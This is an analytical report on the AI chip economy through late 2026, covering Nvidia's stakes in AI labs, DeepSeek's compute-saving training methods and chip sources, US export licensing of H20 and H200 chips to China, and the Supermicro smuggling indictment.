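Nvidia faces a similar choice, because it sells GPUs to nearly every large AI company and cannot fill every order at once. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. That rule favours companies that already have buildings and power, but it still leaves Nvidia plenty of discretion because many customers are ready at the same time.

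Nvidia invests in some of these customers. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two months later it promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. It then agreed to buy $10 billion of non-voting shares alongside Anthropic's public offering, as part of a $26 billion purchase by chip and cloud suppliers including Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Micron.

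A stake in a lab gives Nvidia a reason to favor it over others, though outsiders can't check whether it does. A simpler motive is to protect its sales. Anthropic can use Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so Nvidia risks losing a very large customer to them. AMD, which also wants Anthropic's business, has committed to buy up to $5 billion of its shares and to supply it with computing capacity that both companies expect to be worth more than $20 billion.

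### Whether the deals finance their own demand

Critics call these arrangements circular. A supplier invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on the supplier's chips, and the supplier reports the payment as revenue. The lab can then show growth, which raises its valuation and the value of the supplier's stake. Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic in 2023, and Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic spent much of it on the two companies' cloud services. Amazon later recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares.

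The worry comes from the dot-com boom around 2000, when makers of network equipment lent customers money to buy their products. When those customers failed, the makers lost the loans and the future sales. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, replied in October 2025 that today's companies have more capital and a clearer way to make money from what they build. She still considered the concern reasonable, partly because nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025).

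Anthropic's accounts since then support her reply, at least for current spending. In 2025 the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and earned about $4.6 billion, so investors covered the difference. By the first half of 2026, its revenue comfortably exceeded its compute spending, so customers outside the circle were paying enough to cover it.

The objection is stronger when applied to future spending. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing power and chips through 2045, and it can't back out of most of it. Spread evenly over 19 years, that is about $47 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Payments will be higher than that over the next decade because the large cloud contracts end by 2036. Anthropic's revenue must keep growing quickly to cover them. If it doesn't, Google could lose money on its Anthropic shares and its lease guarantees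 at the same time as Anthropic struggles to make its minimum payments.

### Access for new labs

Renting has allowed Anthropic to reach the frontier without first building its own data centres. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and could hardly have built that much itself by then.

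A new lab would find it much harder to do the same today. Suppliers now want multi-year contracts and larger down payments, and the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in the year to October 2026. Arcee, a small developer of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), had secured money and computing capacity from a partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was delayed. Smaller cloud companies offer an alternative to the hyperscalers, but Anthropic is buying heavily from them too, with contracts worth $50 billion with Fluidstack and $41.3 billion with Lambda.

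Competition authorities began to examine these partnerships when they were much smaller. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. They warned that such partnerships could make it harder for labs to change suppliers, limit other developers' access to compute, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs' technology and business. They didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

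Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered only whether the same partnerships counted as mergers it could investigate, and decided that none did. It reached that decision on Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024, partly because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million. Anthropic's worldwide revenue that year was only $386 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, but the company almost certainly earns more than £70 million in Britain now.

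In November 2024, the authority found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. Google has since invested far more, although its shares still carry no voting rights. Any influence it has now would come mainly from Anthropic's need for Google's chips.

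## DeepSeek's training runs on restricted and domestic chips

When Anthropic ran short of chips, it could turn to several American suppliers. US export controls keep the best American chips from Chinese labs, so those labs have had more reason to find ways to use fewer chips. The best-known attempt came from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that publishes its models' weights and detailed accounts of how it trained them. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that matched the leading American models of mid-2024 in DeepSeek's own tests. The company put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million.

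### The V3 training run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 US export rules, but tighter rules in 2023 stopped its sale to China too.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the model's training into three stages. The main stage, pre-training, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days, during which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek then used 119,000 GPU-hours to teach the model to handle longer texts and only 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

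Outsiders can check whether that is enough computing for such a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so pre-training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

The H800s could have performed 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP in 2.664 million hours at their peak 16-bit speed. They therefore reached about 35% of that peak, which is good but believable, and at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese labs. Explaining the run doesn't require hidden chips.

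The run was small by American standards. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is three to fifteen times higher.

### How DeepSeek saved compute and memory

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute after the 2022 export controls. The timing suggests that the controls encouraged the shift but doesn't prove it. DeepSeek's V3 combined several compute-saving methods.

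**Mixture of experts.** In an ordinary ("dense") model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 256 small ones, called experts, plus one more that every token uses. A small routing calculation scores the 256 experts for each token. The model then runs the token through the eight highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A dense model of the same size would need about 18 times as much arithmetic per token, but it might also be a better model, so that figure may overstate the real saving. The method doesn't reduce storage, because any expert may be needed next and all 671 billion parameters have to stay in memory.

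The experts are on different chips, so if too many tokens go to the same few experts, some chips fall behind while others wait. To balance the load, DeepSeek added a small number to each expert's score, lowering it after any training step in which the expert had too much work and raising it when the expert had too little. Tokens also have to travel between chips, and the H800's links are slow. The chips would otherwise have spent about as long exchanging data as computing, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote software that moves the data for one batch while the chips compute on another.

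**Compressed attention memory.** A language model uses all the earlier tokens to write the next one. To avoid recalculating them each time, it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values. This store (the KV cache) grows with every token and takes up high-bandwidth memory. V3 compresses the keys and values into one much shorter list of numbers, which it stores and expands when needed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%. Most of the benefit comes at inference, because a chip can serve more users at once when each user's cache is smaller.

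Labs had usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of its training and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Numbers of 8 bits take half the space and, in theory, let the chip calculate twice as fast, but they can represent very few different values. Before converting a table of numbers, the software scales it so that the largest one fits, and a single extreme value can then round many small ones to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale (128 at a time for the data passing through the model, blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters), so an extreme value affects only the numbers in its own group. It also found that the H800 lost accuracy when adding up long sums in 8-bit mode, so it moved the partial sums to more precise circuits at regular intervals.

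DeepSeek tested the 8-bit method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions' error. The full doubling in speed is harder to achieve. The V3 run reached only about 17% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The $5.576 million covers chip time for the official training run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial runs to test architectures, methods and data. It also excludes salaries. During post-training, DeepSeek trained V3 on reasoning from one of its R1 models, which it had not yet released. The figure probably excludes the cost of building that model too.

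The trial runs may have cost several times as much as the final one. Denain and Wu found that final runs took between 10% and 23% of spending on research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research compute behind V3 would have cost between $24 million and $56 million. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek may have worked quite differently from those companies.

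The rent is also hypothetical, since DeepSeek describes the machines as its own cluster. An owner pays for chips whether or not a final training run is using them. Renting 2,048 H800s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million, and DeepSeek needed more chips to serve its users. The total number of chips it has isn't public.

### The claims of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 has the same architecture as V3, but DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1.

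DeepSeek's chatbot became very popular within days, and the low cost of its models alarmed investors. US and European technology shares lost $1 trillion in value as a result, according to *DeepSeek limits access to its AI model as demand strains capacity* (Wong, 2025). Some argued that if a frontier model could be built for a few million dollars, American labs were wasting money on chips and export controls had failed.

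V3 showed that a lab with restricted chips could train a strong model in a small final run, which cost $5.6 million. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is the roughly $500 million it spent on the final runs of its released models in 2024, but many people compared V3's cost with an American lab's entire budget. DeepSeek still looks very economical against the $500 million, though that figure covers more than one model.

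DeepSeek saved some of the cost of V3 by following other labs, since the model appeared seven months after GPT-4o. Matching an earlier frontier cheaply is impressive, but we can't infer from it what reaching the next one would cost.

However cheaply it had trained its models, DeepSeek also needed computing power to serve its new users, and it was running short within weeks of supposedly proving that labs needed less. It restricted new sign-ups to people with mainland Chinese phone numbers. By 6 February 2025 a shortage of servers had led it to stop letting developers buy more credit for its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

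### V4's larger run and smaller memory

DeepSeek published a preview of V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3, and the full release in August. In September it released V4.1-Flash, a smaller model built for low-cost use. The table applies the same rule of thumb to each model. The results exclude post-training, which has become a much bigger part of the work since V3.

| Model | First released | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
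|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus a separate memory module | 8 billion (reading) or 16 billion (writing) | 45 trillion | At most 4.3×10²⁴ FLOP |

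V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much compute as V3's. At V3's efficiency, that would be 7.9 million H800-hours, or about $16 million at $2 an hour. V4-Pro's pre-training compute is only about equal to the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, a model two years older.

The new savings are largest for long texts, such as the records an AI agent builds up during a task. Some of V4's layers merge the cache entries of every four tokens into one, then use only the most relevant merged entries (1,024 of them in V4-Pro). Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the merged entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. Every layer can also use the latest 128 tokens unmerged. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per generated token and 10% of the cache memory that V3.2, an earlier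 model, needed.

V4.1-Flash's cache is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than one gigabyte. In DeepSeek's tests before post-training, the model was comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, although the table lists less than half as much pre-training compute for it. DeepSeek credits this performance to better data as well as the new design.

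These results come from DeepSeek's own evaluations. V4-Pro scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and DeepSeek concluded from this that it was about three to six months behind the best models. It also found that V4.1-Flash still trailed much larger models on agent tasks that need expert scientific knowledge.

### Which chips DeepSeek used for V4

Mint reported in January 2026, citing people familiar with the work, that DeepSeek had tested chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers during 2025 while developing its new flagship model, but that the results were unacceptable and it turned to Nvidia's chips for some of the training. Chinese chips may have been used for the rest.

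In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H100 and which the US did not allow Nvidia to ship to China. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official wouldn't explain how the government knew, so outsiders couldn't judge the claim at the time.

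In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reports that the weights of DeepSeek's V4 match Blackwell chips, while those of its earlier models match Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed. How a GPU arranges those numbers depends on how many processing blocks the chip has. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost untouched, so someone who finds the right seed can work out which kind of chip produced them.

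DePue tested 469 rows of V4-Flash's weights. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of them, 445 bit for bit, but an H100 could not reproduce them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports these figures and some reasons for caution. DePue says that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he doesn't name them, and by mid-November no outside group had repeated all of his tests on physical chips. The data he had published by then didn't include V4-Pro.

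A lab could also fill in the starting numbers on one machine and train on another, but that seems odd for a whole model. Together, the fingerprint and the two press reports make it likely that DeepSeek did much of V4's training on Blackwell chips. The fingerprint can't show where the chips were, though. DeepSeek could have rented them in another country, which US rules still allowed when it trained V4.

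### V5 and Huawei's Ascend chips

DeepSeek has gone back to Huawei for its next flagship model, V5. Two reports from early November describe a plan to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) says that DeepSeek had used Ascend mainly for inference until then. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) says that full training on the newest Ascend is planned for 2027. Later in November, Hindustan Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that training on Ascend had already begun. The accounts are compatible if DeepSeek has started with smaller runs and will do the main one in 2027, but none of the reports says so.

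Training is harder than inference on a new kind of chip because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. In the most relevant, though modest, success so far, a Huawei-led team said in June 2026 that it had post-trained all of V4-Pro's parameters on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The claim came from the Shenzhen city government, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training took less than 0.2% of the GPU-hours used to train V3. The share is surely higher now, but the team still started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

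DeepSeek has been preparing its software for Ascend since V4. It divides the model's experts into small groups, so that chips compute on one group while the data for the next arrives, and has tested this technique on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. Inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with ordinary methods. The technique also makes DeepSeek less dependent on fast links, because a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second needs a link of only about 163 gigabytes per second to avoid waiting for data.

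By September, DeepSeek and Huawei had also tuned code together for a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). They used TileLang, a programming language that works with several makes of chip, so that developers can move away from Nvidia's software at lower cost. But a full training run needs far more than 128 chips, and V3 used 16 times as many. If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Ascend, that will be much stronger evidence for Chinese hardware than anything so far.

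### Limits on the chatbot

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was getting chips, not money. Users saw the effects of the shortage again over the weekend of 15 November 2026. DeepSeek's free app and website stopped continuing conversations that had been inactive for more than about a week, cut the longest single input to roughly 40,000 Chinese characters, and locked people out once they reached a daily quota. The limits didn't apply to the paid API. Some users had spent months in one conversation with a character they treated as a partner, and the app's rating in Xiaomi's store fell to 2.6 out of five, according to City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill*.

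DeepSeek made no public announcement, but some users saw a message that gave insufficient computing power as the reason. People familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that DeepSeek was moving capacity to training. CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026) points to growing demand and reports eight outages since the start of October. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, V4.1-Flash handled 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of 19 October, nine times as many as the week before. Anyone with enough chips can run V4.1-Flash, so some of that traffic may have gone to other companies' servers.

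Both causes could be contributing, since extra users and a large training run would use the same chips. If V5 is training on Ascend, the two compete especially directly, because DeepSeek had been using Ascend chips to serve its models. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba told Hindustan Times that their research had also slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power.

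DeepSeek is trying to get more computing power. Megaobzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT* describes an unconfirmed order for 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, intended for inference. Each chip has about half an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, so the order would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, under 5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. According to CNews, DeepSeek also plans a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028. OpenAI had nearly two gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

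## Nvidia's H20 and H200: chips licensed for sale to China

Chinese labs have also been able to buy some of Nvidia's chips legally, but only if the United States licenses the sale and China lets the chips in. In 2025 and 2026 the US licensed two models, the H20 and the much faster H200. China admitted only a small share of the H200s that the US approved, and Nvidia stopped sending them in November 2026.

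### The H20

The US rules of 2023 ended sales of the H800 in China, so Nvidia designed the H20 to replace it. The rules limited how fast a chip could calculate but not how fast it could read from memory. Nvidia therefore made the H20 slower at arithmetic but gave it memory nearly as fast as in the company's best chips. The table compares the H20 with the H200 and with the B300, from the newer Blackwell generation. The figures are rounded from Nvidia's published specifications, with TPP calculated for 16-bit numbers.

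| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | US licensing policy for China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| B300 | About 36,000 | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

The H20 has about 15% of the H200's processing performance but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to generate each new token, so bandwidth often limits inference more than processing performance does. The H20 is therefore useful for serving users but poorly suited to training.

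In April 2025 the US began to require a licence for the H20 as well, which halted shipments. In July it assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, and it began issuing them in August, according to Share Price Target's *US licenses Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) to export chips to China*. Nvidia had already ordered another 300,000 H20s.

By December, however, China was refusing to let H20s in. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2025) argued that the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips.

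### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the US had approved for China. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, with more and faster memory.

According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, and the government collects a 25% import duty before they go to China. The detour is probably meant to make the tax legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

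The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had reviewed license applications for such chips with a "presumption of denial", meaning it expected to refuse them. The new rule moved some chips to case-by-case review, under which officials may approve a sale but don't have to.

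To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, and the B300 meets neither. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit just under these limits, as it did with the H20 under earlier ones.

BIS also capped the quantity. The total TPP of a given chip shipped to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the total TPP of that chip shipped to American customers for use in the United States since its commercial launch. For example, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers for domestic use, it could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

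The seller has to certify that its exports won't delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from those orders. This is hard to promise under a strict reading, because American labs want more chips than they can buy, but BIS allows for "normal lead times". The condition on factories covers foundries, which make processors, and doesn't mention HBM, the scarcer component.

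Before the chips leave the United States, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the specifications. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers, and it can't give military users access. If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other countries. The buyer also needs BIS's approval to pass models trained on the chips to users not named in the application. American officials would find it hard to check whether the buyer was keeping these promises once the chips were in China.

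The rule doesn't mention the 25% payment, which the government charges separately as a tariff. The easier review applies only to chips going from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted to own such chips elsewhere.

### What China received

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security approved 879,868. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these normally confidential figures on 19 November 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the approvals included 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and similar numbers of AMD chips for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The committee's documents listed these orders as "not shipped".

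About ten companies had US clearance by May, but none had received an H200, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

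The main obstacle to H200 sales was the Chinese government. Soon after Trump's announcement, it asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered making them buy Chinese chips too. The Information reported in July 2026 that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference.

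ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The US had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That left them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

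In early November Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries the Reuters report.

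The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, not only the H200. In the previous quarter, China accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or under $1 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, sales from the two quarters would cover at most about 113,000 H200s. Nvidia may still have owned much of the stockpile and not yet counted it as sold, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

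### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned five days earlier, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

There are at least two plausible reasons why Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips to China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Nvidia was also under political pressure at home. The US had announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad the day before,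 and investigators were looking into the smuggling of Nvidia chips.

At the start of December 2026, the H200 is legal to sell to China but almost impossible to get there through official channels. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, from late November, describes case-by-case licensing as still in force. But Nvidia isn't shipping the chip, China hasn't approved large imports, and Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China in its revenue forecast for the current quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

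Chinese companies have been trying to buy weaker Nvidia products instead. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The size of the order suggests that they are short of computing power, though it doesn't show how many cards will arrive.

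### A forecast for 2026

Early in 2026, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast how much AI computing power China would acquire that year, excluding rented chips. His central estimate was the equivalent of 320,000 B300s, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to come from legally imported H200s and 25% from Huawei's Ascend chips made in China. He expected the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad through intermediaries.

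His 60% comes to 192,000 B300-equivalents, or about 440,000 H200s at the 16-bit speeds in the table. The reported deliveries were about 10,000 H200s each for "several" companies. If "several" means three to ten, the total is 30,000 to 100,000, less than a quarter of what he expected.

We don't yet have good totals for the other sources. If they match Grunewald's forecast exactly, legal H200s would make up roughly 9 to 26% of China's acquisitions instead of 60%. The total would be about 140,000 to 170,000 B300-equivalents, around the bottom of his interval. The result could still change if China releases the stockpile in December, but nothing suggests that it is about to.

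Grunewald's forecast was wrong mainly because of the Chinese government's decisions. BIS approved enough chips in six months to meet the forecast, and if the Hong Kong stockpile is as large as reported, Nvidia shipped enough too. Legal imports would exceed his estimate if the stockpiled chips counted as acquired, but deliveries to the mainland are the better test because a lab can't train a model on chips in storage.

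### The argument over selling

Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They write software for the chips they have, and adapting it to another make takes time and money. A ban forces them to switch and gives Huawei new customers, whose money and experience help it improve its chips. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler made a similar case for the January rule, saying controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

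DeepSeek and Huawei have tuned software that makes it easier to stop using Nvidia chips, which gives this argument some support. But Nvidia would have a reason to make the argument whether or not it was true. China provided 20 to 25% of its revenue before the export controls, according to McGuire. The same share of the latest quarter's $115.8 billion would be $23 billion to $29 billion, about ten times what Nvidia earned in China from licensed Hopper chips.

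McGuire answers that Huawei's chips are too few and too slow to replace Nvidia's. He calculates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. He assumes that Huawei will make one million AI chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, at the high end of public estimates, and cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. Even if all three million Huawei chips performed that well, they would equal only 1.8 million H100s, so three million H200s would exceed Huawei's production for both years.

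The figure of three million chips is the weak part of the calculation. It is more than three times the number BIS approved in the first six months and at least thirty times the number that apparently reached the mainland. But McGuire's concern doesn't depend on so large a number. The approved chips alone would have exceeded the 600,000 H100-equivalents that his assumptions imply for Huawei in 2026. Even the 10,000 H200s that several companies each received are nearly five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

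Critics also object to the buyers. More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military, including Alibaba and Tencent. These companies are also large commercial businesses, so being listed doesn't show that the chips were for military use. McGuire doubted that the Commerce Department had done "any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements. Nvidia said its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

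Limiting sales protects the American lead but weakens Nvidia's case for selling, because a small number of chips won't keep a whole industry dependent on Nvidia's software. Sales large enough to do that would give Chinese labs much more computing power. The tradeoff is between the long-term benefit of holding back Huawei and the immediate drawback of helping Chinese labs, and neither side has a good measure of that benefit.

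China's behaviour makes that benefit look smaller. McGuire had read China's refusal of the H20 as a bid for better chips, but when the US offered the H200, China still restricted imports for most of a year while its companies paid very high prices for the few available. China seems to genuinely want to avoid depending on US chips. The government admits some H200s for training and steers inference towards Chinese chips, which gives its companies Nvidia chips where Huawei is weakest and still leaves Huawei a large market.

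## Supermicro, Megaspeed and the estimates of smuggled chips

Chinese companies have also obtained Nvidia chips illegally. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggling has brought China about as much computing power as all its legal imports of AI chips, roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents from each. The trade has no official records, so the estimates start from cases that prosecutors and journalists have found. The two largest cases involve servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company, and chips imported by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

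### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges accusing three people linked to Supermicro of conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without a licence. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, which it calls "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025.

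The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought, though people often quote it as the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors put a figure on only one part of the alleged smuggling, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege, in a passage of the indictment quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), that "most" of the servers Company-1 bought ended up in China, which would put the total above $1.25 billion.

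Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is the best proof so far that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's or Chang's guilt, or how many servers reached China. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

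Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) reports that two of the company's directors began an internal investigation in April. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal server exports to China, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

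### The gap in Megaspeed's inventory

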